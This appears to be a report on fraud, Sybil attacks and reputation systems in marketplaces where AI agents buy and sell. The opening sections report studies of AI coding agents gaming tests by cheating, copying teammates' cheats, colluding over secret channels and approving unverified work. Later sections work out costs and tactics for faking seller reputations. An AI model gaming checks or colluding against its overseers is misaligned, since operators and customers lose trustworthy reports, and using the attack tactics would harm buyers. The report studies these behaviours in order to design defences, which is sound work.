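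Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite ranking with earlier models. They trained small models to cheat, then showed other models the resulting code as examples. When shown examples of one of the cheats, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and could try again, it cheated in up to 25% of those cases. A marketplace couldn't safely assume that a model that passed one such test would pass another.

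Hu and colleagues also found that cheats got more work. They asked a coordinating agent to assign each task to one of four programmers based on their past results. Several models in that role chose the cheat more often than they chose an honest version of the same programmer. The coordinator, which wasn't cheating and had no stake in the fraud, trusted a record of passed tests as a customer might trust a record of completed sales.

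### Telling collusion from imitation

If 50 agents on a marketplace start producing the same kind of fake result, they may have agreed to do it, picked it up from one another, or arrived at it separately because they are copies of the same model. A detector has to look for different evidence in each case.

Agents that collude deliberately may leave messages, but these can be unreliable evidence of collusion. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel while they worked on a shared task with others. Most of the models tested colluded to some extent without being asked to. But in one of the paper's examples, an agent's message proposes dividing up the tasks to avoid duplication, which a human manager would probably welcome. Other agents plotted in writing but then often acted honestly. An investigator would need to check whether the plotters'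 actions favoured them at the others' expense.

Agents can also settle into approving each other's work without agreeing to. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule that they could accept it only after reading the complete log. The log was always too long to send, so the rule required them to reject everything, but accepting usually earned a higher reward. Many pairs learned to accept anyway. Some agreed on it openly, but pairs running on GPT-6 Luna never did, so searching their messages for a deal would have found nothing. The evidence was that each agent approved work without having received the complete log.

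After Cahyono told pairs that the reward had ended, both agents still accepted unverified work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6 Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Erasing both agents' memories stopped this. It is debatable whether this was collusion in the ordinary sense, because the agents had been ignoring a rule they could not follow. When they could exchange full logs, and so could see bad work, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

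An agent that copies another's trick must have seen it first. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, let each see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Detecting this pattern requires a log of which agent read what, and when. Comparing submissions for shared text could easily miss it, since every cheating agent wrote original code in the experiment where Vaid checked. Looking for a common funder might also miss it, because agents with unrelated operators can read the same public record.

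Banning the agent that started the habit also does little about the agents that have already learned from it. But the habit doesn't necessarily last. When the agents in Vaid's networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

Copies that never communicate leave no messages and no sequence. The 30 agents that cheated after reading one sentence had each worked alone, but to an outsider they would have looked like an organised group. One way to test whether agents were in contact is to give a fresh copy of the model the same instructions in isolation. Contact becomes a much better explanation if the copy almost never cheats, but it isn't needed to explain the cheating if the copy cheats about as often as the others did.

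In Agent Bazaar's pricing market, five firms running on the same model sold the same product. They could see one another's past prices but couldn't send each other messages. When the firms ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, their prices settled at nearly twice their costs and none went bankrupt. When they ran on Gemini 3 Flash, they undercut each other until 13 of the 15 firms across three runs had failed. An investigator who saw only the Claude firms' steady, profitable prices might well mistake them for the work of a cartel.

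Customers can also look coordinated. If a thousand strangers use the same model as a shopping assistant, many may choose the same seller on the same day. But their money wouldn't come back to them, as it does in a closed loop of payments.

### Whether agents would report one another

Some agents report cheating, including their own. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which AI research agents gamed their scoring. In two of them, the agents mentioned the exploit in their reports before the operator noticed it in the scores. Reading such reports takes very little effort, but it would not have caught the other two incidents.

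A Google DeepMind case study published in September 2026 examined cheating in a swarm of research agents. Some agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but, according to Vaid, had no tools to stop it from spreading.

Vaid's experiments suggest that warnings work best early. When the team record showed a cheat without a label, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a related experiment with teams of six, one warning reduced the number from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A warning written as a note in the shared record, above an honest agent's code, had almost no effect. Vaid arranged for the warnings to appear, so these experiments tested whether agents listen to warnings, not how often they give them.

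A reward can also lead a newly added honest agent to collude. When Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair and stopped the reward, the new agent never approved unverified work. When the reward continued, the pair colluded again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6 Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek. A marketplace that relies on agents to report fake sales would undermine that reporting by paying them for recorded sales.

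Agents whose only job is to check others have done better. Those tested by Hu and colleagues blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests, which is a good reason to hide a seller's sales and ratings from whoever inspects its work.

In a closed loop, the agents with information about the fraud all have the same operator, which can instruct them not to report it or give them no way to contact the marketplace. Outsiders see only the public record and may have no dealings with the seller. Reports are also as easy to fake as ratings. An operator with 30 identities could file 30 complaints against a rival, so a marketplace would be wise to treat a report as a reason to trace the payments, not as proof of fraud.

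## Ratings that count only money paid to trusted sellers

If every account has an equal say, an operator with 30 identities can outvote honest customers. A buyer could instead start from the few sellers it already trusts, and believe strangers only as far as past dealings connect them to those sellers. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that scores giving every account an equal say can't resist Sybil identities, and gave conditions under which scores that start from trusted sellers can.

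### Copying the whole network

The impossibility result covers every "symmetric" score, meaning one that depends only on the pattern of ratings or payments and not on which account is which. An operator can match the best seller on a site by opening one fake account for every existing account and having the fakes rate one another exactly as the originals did. The two networks are then identical, so the fake best seller gets the same symmetric score as the real one. Copying every rating in the ERC-8004 registry on Base this way would cost about $330 in network fees.

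The exact claim concerns rank. A score is "rank-Sybilproof" if opening extra accounts never lets an operator catch up with someone who used to be ahead. The operator may divide the trust that others have placed in it among its accounts, but can't add to the total. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides, notes that no symmetric score passes this test even if the operator may open only one extra account. (A site could escape by giving everyone the same score, since nobody would then be ahead.)

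A score computed from one buyer's viewpoint isn't symmetric, because it treats that buyer's account differently from all the others. However good the copy is, the buyer has never dealt with anyone in it. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, says full personalisation is necessary to resist Sybil identities. That is slightly more than the impossibility result requires, since a marketplace could also break the symmetry by starting from a list of sellers it had checked itself.

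### Maximum flow and the eBay test

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) describes a system for calculating how far a buyer on an auction site should trust a stranger. The system links two users who have traded successfully and weights the link by the total value of those trades. (Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, also called Bazaar, is unrelated.)

In the Bazaar paper's example, A wants to buy something from D for $10. The two have never traded, but both have traded with B and C. The links on the path through B are worth $10 and $2, and those on the path through C are worth $15 and $10. A path can carry no more than its smallest link, so B's path carries $2 and C's carries $10. The maximum flow from A to D is therefore $12, which is more than the price, so Bazaar allows the purchase.

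The same number can be found by looking for the links with the smallest total value whose removal would leave no path from A to D. Here, those are the $2 link and the $10 link. A set of links whose removal separates two users is called a cut, and the smallest total value of any cut always equals the maximum flow. The flow therefore can't exceed the total value of any cut. Suppose a scammer owns five accounts that have "traded" thousands of dollars among themselves, but only one of them has ever dealt with an outsider, for $5. That single link is a cut, so no honest user can have a flow of more than $5 to any of the five.

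New accounts can't raise the scammer's score, but they may still improve its rank. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) write in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow is rank-Sybilproof, while Loiseau says it isn't. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose trust runs one way, with $10 from the buyer to V, $7 from the buyer to W, and $5 from V to W. W scores $12 and V scores $10. V then splits into two accounts. One keeps the $10 link from the buyer, the other keeps the $5 link to W, and no link connects the two. W's score falls to $7, so V's first account, which still scores $10, ranks above W.

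Bazaar also prevents a scammer from using the same trust twice. When A pays D, Bazaar takes $10 off the links between them ($2 on B's path and $8 on C's) until A reports back. In the meantime, A's flow to D is only $2. Positive feedback restores the links and adds a direct $10 link between A and D, while negative feedback makes the reduction permanent. If A gives neutral feedback or none, Bazaar restores the links but doesn't add a new one.

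A group of scammers can therefore steal no more than the value of its successful trades with honest users. One eBay user stole over $717,000 by using 260 accounts and inventing feedback. Under Bazaar, that user would first have needed at least that much in successful trades with honest users. Those trades could be purchases, though, because the links between users don't record who bought and who sold. A patient scammer could raise the limit by buying phones from honest sellers, leaving good feedback, and reselling the phones at a small loss.

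Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, covering 8.9 million purchases in five categories. They built the network from a random 80% of the feedback and replayed the rest, using only people with at least five trades. Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1.1% (clothes) and 4.7% (electronics) of the purchases that had ended in positive feedback. By a separate calculation, it would have flagged £164,792 worth of auctions that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total.

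Bad sales were rare, so even those low error rates would have interrupted many honest purchases. If the rates held for all the purchases in the data, Bazaar would have wrongly flagged about 187,000 of them, or one for every 88 pence of disputed goods. A longer history would have created more links and fewer false positives, but users with fewer than five trades would have done worse. Post and colleagues suggest sending flagged purchases through escrow instead of blocking them, but the escrow service that eBay recommended charged at least $22, and the average purchase was £14.

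Newcomers to Bazaar have no links. Friends can lend them some, but risk losing their own links if the newcomer cheats. Alternatively, a newcomer can deposit money with the marketplace and receive links of the same value.

### Vouching for any number of strangers

Under maximum flow, no fake account can score more than the cheat's real one, but a hundred fakes can each score just as much. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studied how this affects networks whose members work for one another without payment, such as file-sharing networks. Members report who has worked for whom, and nobody can check the reports. Each member then helps whoever has the best score, which is the flow of work from that person to the member minus the flow back.

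Suppose J has done 10 units of work for I. J opens three fake accounts and reports that each did 10 units of work for J. Each fake can now draw on J's 10-unit link to I, so each scores 10 and can ask I for help. J can open more fakes whenever it wants more help, without doing any more work.

Seuken and Parkes proved that this isn't a quirk of one formula. The cheat's gain can grow without limit, while its own work stays fixed, under any scoring rule that meets four conditions:

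- Accounts that have neither given nor received work don't affect anyone's score.
- Renaming accounts, other than that of the person doing the scoring, doesn't change the scores.
- No false report can ever raise the liar's own score or lower a competitor's.
- A member who has done enough work for you can vouch for any number of strangers, and you will help every one of them.

Under the first two conditions, a fake stranger looks exactly like a real one, so anyone who would help a hundred real strangers on J's word will also help a hundred fake ones.

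If J is guaranteed to be able to vouch for only one stranger, a scoring rule can stop the unlimited version by using up J's credit as the strangers draw on it. J can still get some free help through a fake. Preventing that means giving up either vouching or the third condition. One rule that prevents it counts whatever J's strangers consume against J, but this gives an honest J a reason not to report that someone helped it.

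Stannat and colleagues found a mistake in a 2011 version of this work, which had counted the attack as free although J must first do some real work for I. Seuken and Parkes agreed, and the 2014 theorem does count that work. Stannat and colleagues also proved that a scoring rule limits the cheat's total score, relative to what its real work earned, if it meets these five conditions:

- An account scores above zero only if a chain of recorded work connects it to the person doing the scoring.
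- Any number of accounts vouched for side by side score no more in total than one would alone.
- The total score of a chain of accounts, each vouching for the next, stays finite however long the chain gets.
- An account reached by several paths scores no more than separate accounts at the end of each path would score in total.
- Trust passed along a path never exceeds its weakest step.

Their proof also uses a sixth condition, that the second account in a chain scores no more than the first would alone. The second condition does the most to stop J, but it also hurts honest people the most. If J introduces ten real newcomers, they must share the score that one would have received. The protection is also loose, because a cheat's gain would still count as limited if it got back a thousand times what it put in.

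An operator can move money between its own wallets about as cheaply as it can file a false report, so rankings based on a public ledger have the same problem.

### Anduin's route from a known seller to a new one

In November 2026, Ramji and colleagues, most of whom work at Circle, which issues USDC, proposed a ranking called Anduin. It uses only payments already on the ledger, so it needs no reviews, deposits or new software for sellers.

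Suppose an agent has paid $4 to a weather service and wants to find a translation service. Anduin looks for other customers of the weather service and checks which translators they have paid. Each route runs from the buyer to a known seller, then to a fellow customer of that seller, and then to the new seller. Anduin ignores payments that are not on such a route. One fellow customer has paid $8 to the weather service and $8 to a translator. A second has paid $1 to each.

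Let *b* be the buyer, *p* a known seller, *c* a fellow customer and *q* the new seller. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the total that *x* has paid *y*. The overlap between *b* and *c* is the sum, over all known sellers *p*, of the smaller of *w*(*b*, *p*) and *w*(*c*, *p*). Ramji and colleagues tried three formulas.

| Rule | Score of the new seller *q* | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Maximum flow from *b* to *q* | $4 |
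| Sum | The smaller of overlap(*b*, *c*) and *w*(*c*, *q*), added up over all *c* | $5 |
| Amplified | Maximum flow after multiplying each *w*(*b*, *p*) by the number of fellow customers who have paid both *p* and *q* | $8 |

Under the flow rule, the buyer's own $4 limits the flow. Many new sellers reach that limit and tie, so the rule is poor at ranking them. The sum rule lets each fellow customer use the buyer's $4 separately, so the first contributes $4 and the second $1. The amplified rule doubles the buyer's $4 to $8 because two fellow customers chose the translator. Those two could carry $9 between them, so the flow is the full $8.

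Suppose the translator is fake and its only customers are the operator's own wallets. Every route to it must pass from a known seller to one of those wallets, and that step can carry only what the wallet has paid the known seller. Those payments form a cut, so if they total *m* dollars, the maximum flow can't exceed *m*. The same limit applies under the amplified rule, which multiplies only the buyer's own payments and doesn't change this cut. Under the sum rule, each wallet's overlap with the buyer can't exceed what the wallet paid the known sellers, so the total across all the wallets is also at most *m*.

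An operator that has paid only $3 to the weather service can't raise the fake translator's score above $3, even if it opens a million wallets and sends a million dollars around its own loop. It can reach that limit by splitting the $3 among several wallets and having each pay the same amount to the translator. The flow rule also caps the score at the buyer's own spending, which no operator can raise.

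### The test on 813 buyers

The data covered 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. Ramji and colleagues calculated scores from the 90 days before June 21 and checked them against what buyers did in the following 30 days. They could use only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because the others did not pay an established seller they hadn't paid before. Most of the others bought nothing in that period. The average buyer had 381 new sellers to choose from, so a random guess would put the right one first about 0.3% of the time.

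The researchers also calculated the least an operator would have to spend to put a fake seller first for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking by | Buyers whose next seller came first | Cost of first place | Share of the buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of payments | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | almost 0% |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
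| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% |

Counting fellow customers is ordinary collaborative filtering, the "people who bought this also bought" method. It is personal to each buyer but still cheap to fool, because one tiny payment to a known seller makes a wallet a fellow customer. Counting all payments looks safe only at the very top of the ranking, where an operator would need 12.8 million fake payments, while a place in the top 25 costs $310.

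The headline accuracy of 23.6% comes from a different version of the amplified rule, one that takes the logarithm of each amount so that large payments count for less. Ramji and colleagues report no attack cost for that version. The version that costs $8,259 to fool got 22.8% right, slightly less than collaborative filtering. The gap is about three buyers out of 813, so the two are about equally accurate. Anduin's advantage is that fooling it costs 23 times as much. That advantage shrinks to 11 times for an operator who only wants a place in the top 25, which costs $554 under the amplified rule and $50 under collaborative filtering.

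Accuracy here means predicting the next purchase, whether or not the buyer was happy with it. Anduin removed only payments from a wallet to itself. Most x402 payments on Base stayed within linked groups of wallets, so some of the 813 "buyers" may have been scripted to pay one seller after another, all run by the buyer's own operator. Those purchases would be easy to predict but wouldn't help identify good sellers.

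Weighting each link by the number of days on which the buyer paid did even better, at 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of the main cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting. An operator promoting many sellers could wait for all of them at once, so the delay might not deter it much.

### How an operator could pay less

Reaching every buyer costs $8,259, but a few buyers did most of the spending. The largest had spent $12,612, and first place with that buyer alone costs $291, or 2.3% of its spending. Capturing the 79 largest, who accounted for 91% of the total, costs $5,490. An operator would be wise to start with the largest buyers, since winning 3% of the top buyer's next $12,612 would cover the $291.

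One payment can also promote many fake sellers. The proof limits each seller's score, but Anduin calculates each score separately, and its formulas let money that has supported one seller count again for others. An operator that has paid for first place could have the same wallets pay 24 more of its own sellers and fill the top 25 for little more than the extra network fees. A buyer disappointed by the first seller would find another fake in second place. Stannat and colleagues describe this attack, which uses side-by-side accounts, and Bazaar prevents it by putting trust on hold.

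The calculation treats money paid to known sellers as lost, although the operator receives what it buys. If the operator can resell the data for 60% of the price, the $8,259 loss falls to about $3,300. A firm that already spends thousands of dollars on popular services could make those purchases through the wallets it uses to promote its fake seller, at almost no extra cost.

Network fees can also reduce the cost of an attack. The weighting used to calculate the attack costs adds 1.7 cents to every payment for the network fee. If a facilitator covers that fee, as many did for x402, an operator buying one-cent lookups gets 2.7 cents of weight for each cent it spends. If it made only one-cent purchases, the $8,259 cost could fall to about $3,100. Weighting payments by their dollar amounts alone would close this gap and leave accuracy almost unchanged, at 22.5%.

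The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the fake seller. Amazon sellers got real customers to buy by refunding them privately, and an operator could do the same with agents that already use popular services. Those agents' past spending would raise the fake seller's score, and the operator would pay only the refunds and perhaps a commission. The proof also doesn't cover a seller that earns its customers honestly and starts cheating later.

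The other assumption is that every known seller is honest, and the damage is far greater if this one is false. Suppose a buyer once spent a cent on a decent weather lookup from one of the operator's sellers. That seller is now "known", and the operator's wallets can pay it without losing anything because the money stays with the operator. A thousand wallets could each pay it a cent and pay a new fake seller another cent. Under the sum and amplified rules, the buyer's single one-cent purchase would let the new seller get a score of $10. Under the flow rule, the new seller would gain only one cent. The flow rule is much safer against sellers that turn dishonest, but it put the right seller first for only 4.8% of buyers.

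None of the three formulas helps honest newcomers. A new buyer has no known sellers to start from, so Ramji and colleagues suggest beginning with a curated list. A new seller has no score until a fellow customer tries it. The test also left out sellers with only one customer, so Anduin's accuracy for them is unknown.

### Limiting the loss from each payment

Like Bazaar, *AgentValve* addresses whether a payment should go ahead at all, but no company runs the marketplace. A program on the ledger keeps track of how much each agent is willing to risk on others. When a buyer wants to pay a stranger, the program in one step checks that enough unused trust connects them, sends the payment and reserves that trust. Two payments can't rely on the same trust at the same time, so an operator can't use it to support 25 fake sellers at once, which was possible under Anduin.

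Adding accounts doesn't help the operator either, because the total amount honest buyers have at risk with the group can never exceed what honest agents have agreed to risk on it. Each payment reserves some of that trust. Positive or neutral feedback frees it for the next payment, while negative feedback destroys it.

A malicious buyer could exploit that last rule by complaining about good sellers to destroy trust between honest agents. Bazaar has the same weakness. *AgentValve* requires the attacker to pay honest sellers first, and also limits each path to at most *H* links. Each dollar the attacker has paid to honest sellers can then destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents. With *H* = 4, $1,000 of purchases could destroy $3,000 of trust, and the attacker would keep whatever it had bought. Some of the paper's simulated attacks reached this limit, so a marketplace should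 plan for it.

The researchers also tested the system with up to 10,000 Sybil identities on a network built from eight months of Ethereum transactions. Losses stayed within the limit, but the mathematics already guaranteed this, so the test was mainly a check of the software rather than the idea.

An ordinary payment costs between 4 and 21 cents to approve, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. A purchase would have to be $4 to $21 for that cost to be 1% of the price. Anduin adds nothing to the cost of a payment, so it is more practical for one-cent lookups, where a bad purchase loses the buyer very little.

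*AgentValve* also depends on agents called TrustRoots, which it assumes are honest and which supply the first trust in the network. A new seller pays a fee to get its first link from one of them. This gives honest newcomers a way in, which Anduin lacks, but somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, and every buyer depends on that choice.

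## Deposits, paid checkers and proof of identity

A buyer can't use payment history to judge a seller that has none. A marketplace could instead take a deposit from the seller, pay someone to check its work, or find out who owns the seller. All three measures burden honest agents. Deposits and checkers also work less well against closed loops, because the delivered work is often good.

### How large a deposit has to be

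Suppose a seller gains *g* by cheating on a job. A random check catches it with probability *p*, and a seller that is caught loses both the gain and a deposit of *S*. On average, cheating earns (1 − *p*) × *g* and costs *p* × *S*, so it fails to pay when

*p* × *S* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *g*

The deposit therefore has to be at least *g* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. For a seller that takes one cent for a weather forecast and sends back nonsense, *g* is at most a cent. But faking the same job could be worth far more to a seller that is about to win a contract with $10,000 of profit based on its record.

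| Chance of being caught | Deposit if cheating gains one cent | Deposit if cheating gains $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 cents | $990,000 |
| 10% | 9 cents | $90,000 |
| 50% | 1 cent | $10,000 |

A deposit based on the price of the job would be far too small to deter the seller trying to win the contract, and the marketplace usually can't know that the contract exists. If the seller would keep its gain even after being caught, the deposit has to be the gain divided by the chance of being caught (*g* ÷ *p*), or $1 million at a 1% chance.

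One deposit can't safely cover many jobs at once. Suppose a seller cheats on 1,000 one-cent jobs and the marketplace checks 1% of them. The seller will almost certainly lose its 99-cent deposit but keep about $9.90 from the jobs that nobody checked. To prevent this, the marketplace would need a 99-cent deposit for every open job, or $990 from a seller whose jobs pay $10 in total.

An honest seller eventually gets the $990 back. At 5% annual interest, locking it up costs 14 cents for a day but about $4 for a month, or 40% of the revenue, so fast checks help honest sellers a lot. A seller without $990 can't take the jobs at all. Even small thresholds exclude some users. The agent marketplace dealwork.ai requires a $5 balance to post a job, so a buyer with $4.99 can't post one, according to Nimbus in *The Micro-Balance Problem*.

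Deposits also cost honest sellers money when they are penalized by mistake. If the check wrongly fails 1% of the honest work it examines, a 99-cent deposit costs an honest seller, on average, about 1% of the price of each one-cent job, and the $990,000 deposit costs $99 per job. Gatta and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a larger stake makes cheating less tempting but honest work more expensive, and may also change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

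For fabricated work, *p*, the chance of catching the cheat, is the hardest number to raise. If a check only tests whether the forecast is accurate, a closed loop passes every time, so no deposit is large enough to deter it. Agoragentic took Revenue Cell's $5, but only after an audit had examined who the buyers were.

### A deposit for every identity

A marketplace can also use deposits to make identities expensive, whether or not it catches anyone. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, propose a ledger for agents that requires a minimum deposit for each identity, so *K* identities require *K* times the minimum. They don't set the amount, but say it should exceed what a fake interaction adds to the value of a reputation.

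Their reputation formula also gives weight to the number of different customers, so repeated sales to the same few accounts soon add little. The system would freeze an agent's reputation for review if its customers' activity looked unnatural, such as when every customer bought equally often. That check could catch fake purchases made by a careless script, but it could also flag an honest service with 200 subscribers who each use it once a day.

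If the minimum deposit were $5 per agent, an operator with one seller and 30 buyers would lock up $155. At 5% annual interest, that costs about 65 cents a month, and the operator gets the deposits back unless caught. An honest firm with 31 agents would pay the same. A larger minimum would deter more operators, but also more beginners. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an operator with enough money could still afford the attack.

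### Sellers who stake money on their claims

Sellers can also choose to stake a deposit on what they advertise. This reduced deception in an experiment that Mehta and colleagues ran with 250 people.

The larger the penalty for a false claim, the less often buyers need to challenge false claims to make lying unprofitable compared with honesty. In the simulated market of Lei and colleagues, a successful challenge replaced the seller's income from the sale with a penalty. Suppose a false claim earns $6, an honest high-quality product earns $4 and the penalty is $8. Lying then earns less on average than selling the honest product if buyers successfully challenge more than one in seven false claims.

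Staked claims are attractive because customers do the checking, and they already have the product and a reason to complain. A buyer who has lost one cent has much less reason, especially if making a challenge costs money. Staked claims also don't catch closed loops, because the buyers in them never complain.

### Escrow with a paid checker

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for holding payments between agents in escrow. The client creates a job, names a seller and an evaluator, and locks the price in a program on the ledger. The seller submits a reference to its work. If the evaluator approves the work, the seller gets paid. If the evaluator rejects it or lets the deadline pass, the client can get the money back. The standard has no process for appealing the outcome.

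The evaluator can be a person, an AI agent, a program or the client itself. The published reference code doesn't check that the client, seller and evaluator have different addresses, so one wallet could hire itself and approve its own work, even at a price of zero. Crapis and colleagues also recommend recording completed jobs as positive signals for sellers, possibly in the ERC-8004 registry, so these self-approved jobs would add to the wallet's reputation.

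For small jobs, the fees can be much larger than the payment. A developer in the standard's discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8183*, estimates that a complete job takes five to seven transactions. Ruan and Zhang measured the computation needed for their own escrow design and priced it at Ethereum's rates.

| Escrow for one job | Fees | Multiple of a one-cent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate, Ethereum | $10 to $30 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
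| Ruan and Zhang's escrow, one seller | $1.02 | 102 |
| Developer's estimate, cheaper networks | 1 to 5 cents | 1 to 5 |

The evaluator also has to be paid. Another developer in the *ERC-8183* thread replaced a percentage fee with a fixed one, because half a percent of a $1 job is too little to pay for an evaluation. The fixed fee is capped at the price of the job, so it could leave the seller of a one-cent forecast with nothing.

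This is a general problem with flat fees, which *Bajillion* (2026) calls the main obstacle to tiny payments by agents. Some operators keep small jobs off the ledger. *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, an account of running a job market for agents, recommends settling them in batches and saving full escrow for more valuable work. Batching makes the fees affordable, but outsiders then have to trust the market operator's records of the small jobs.

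Random checks also reduce the cost. If a check costs 5 cents and the marketplace checks one job in 100, checking costs an average of a twentieth of a cent per job. But the deterrence condition then requires a deposit of 99 cents on each one-cent job.

### Re-running work and proving it

A checker can re-run an ordinary program on the same input and compare the results. This is harder with a language model, which may give a different but equally good answer each time. Ruan and Zhang's design can prove that an AI agent followed the ledger's rules, such as answering before collecting payment, but not that its answer was good.

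A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a computation was done correctly without repeating it. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes an escrow that pays only if the proof is valid. For a small AI model, opening and settling one payment took about 970,000 units of gas, the measure of computation used to set network fees. This would cost about 29 cents at the low fee level that Ruan and Zhang consider achievable on a cheaper network. Batching and other changes reduced the gas by about 84%, which would lower the cost to just under 5 cents, still nearly five times the price of a one-cent job.

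The proof also has to cover what the customer asked for. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use the example of sorting a list, where a proof can show that the output is in order and contains exactly the original items, which is all the customer wanted. A proof can also show that a particular model produced a translation, but the translation may still be bad.

Sun and colleagues also tested ERC-8183 with simple tasks whose results a program could check. When an evaluator with free choice followed scripts that included bad decisions, the escrow paid for all 12 bad submissions and only 8 of 16 good ones. Having the evaluator run an objective check stopped all 12 payments for bad work but still left half the good work unpaid, because the evaluator could fail to act. The escrow paid for all 16 good submissions once sellers could trigger the check themselves.

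### Who checks the checker

AI evaluators can judge subjective work, but they approve some bad answers and fail to approve some good ones. Sun and colleagues gave several models 120 answers that people had rated, 72 of them below the passing mark. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, approved 19 of those 72 and failed to approve 19 of the 48 good answers. The hosted Qwen3.6 Plus approved 16 bad answers and failed to approve 25 good ones.

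Adding a second checker helped surprisingly little. When payment also required approval from Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma approved 17 of the 19 bad answers and rejected none, giving no usable verdict on the other two. If *n* checkers' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent checkers. At a correlation of 0.5, nine checkers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and copies of one model would probably do worse.

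A contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread describes a seller that secretly controls the evaluator, delivers nothing and approves its own work. The ledger shows an ordinary completed job. A client that acts as its own evaluator can also cheat, by rejecting good work and taking a refund. Requiring different addresses would not prevent either kind of cheating, since a second wallet costs almost nothing.

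One developer in the thread draws evaluators at random from a pool whose members have made deposits and waited 24 hours. An evaluator's chance of being chosen is proportional to its deposit, so an operator gains nothing by splitting the same money among a hundred identities. But an operator with 20% of the deposits would still be chosen to evaluate about 20% of its own fake jobs. If the operator is also the client, it gets a refund whenever another evaluator rejects the work, so it can keep trying for little more than the fees, unless the rejections damage its reputation.

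Evaluators' deposits can make bribery unprofitable. Suppose a job needs *t* approvals, each evaluator has deposited *b*, and each false approval has a chance *q* of costing the evaluator that deposit. Sun and colleagues show that bribing the evaluators fails to pay when

*b* > *g* ÷ (*t* × *q*)

This condition assumes that the cheat keeps its gain. With three approvals and a 10% chance of a penalty, each evaluator must deposit about 3.3 cents to deter cheating for a one-cent gain, and about $33,000 for a $10,000 gain. Adding evaluators reduces each one's deposit but not the required total, which must exceed *g* ÷ *q*.

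Someone still has to show that an approval was false. This is easy if the job was to sort a list and the list isn't sorted, but much harder if the job was a translation and the result is merely clumsy. Punishing evaluators for false approvals but not for false rejections would also encourage them to reject anything doubtful, which would hurt honest sellers.

Even an honest, independent evaluator would approve the accurate forecasts sold in a closed loop.

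### Filecoin and data that nobody wanted

Filecoin, a storage network that opened in 2020, shows that work can be reliably proven even when there is no demand for it. Storage providers lock up deposits and lose money if they fail to prove every day that they still hold the data they committed to store. Because these proofs reliably reveal missing data, *p* is close to 1, and deposits work well against a provider that deletes its customers' files.

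But Filecoin also pays providers in newly issued tokens, roughly in proportion to the storage they have proved, and a disk full of random numbers passes the same test as a customer's data. Filecoin openly allows providers to commit empty capacity. If it had simply paid more for data stored for customers, providers could have posed as their own customers, paid themselves for storage and collected the extra tokens.

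The Filecoin Plus programme was meant to direct more of the reward to providers that store useful data. Reviewers, first called notaries and later allocators, grant a quota to clients whose data they consider genuine. Storage covered by that quota counts ten times as much towards the reward. If one provider stores 100 terabytes of random numbers and another stores 100 terabytes of data covered by a quota, the second gets 91% of the reward they share.

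The tenfold reward was large enough that a provider might store approved data free or even pay the client for it. It also gave providers a strong reason to invent clients. Participants accused some clients and providers of being the same people, and some reviewers of approving applicants they were connected to. Public scientific datasets were hard to judge because another copy could be a useful backup or just a convenient way to fill a disk. Reviewers asked for more evidence about applicants and whether anyone could retrieve the data, which added paperwork for honest clients. Some participants wanted to drop the tenfold reward.

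The programme left the incentive to store useless data in place and gave people a reason to fake a reviewer's approval. Cryptography can't check whether a reviewer was right to give that approval.

### One credential for each person

An identity check tests who is trading rather than the work, so it can detect some closed loops that a checker would pass. Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person who hasn't already registered, ideally without revealing their name. World, formerly Worldcoin, does this by scanning people's irises. Its software can give each marketplace a different code for the same person, so a marketplace can recognise someone who registers twice but can't use the code to follow them elsewhere.

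EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that World's network could restrict the client and evaluator roles in an escrow to verified people. Agents would still do the work, but each would act for someone with a credential.

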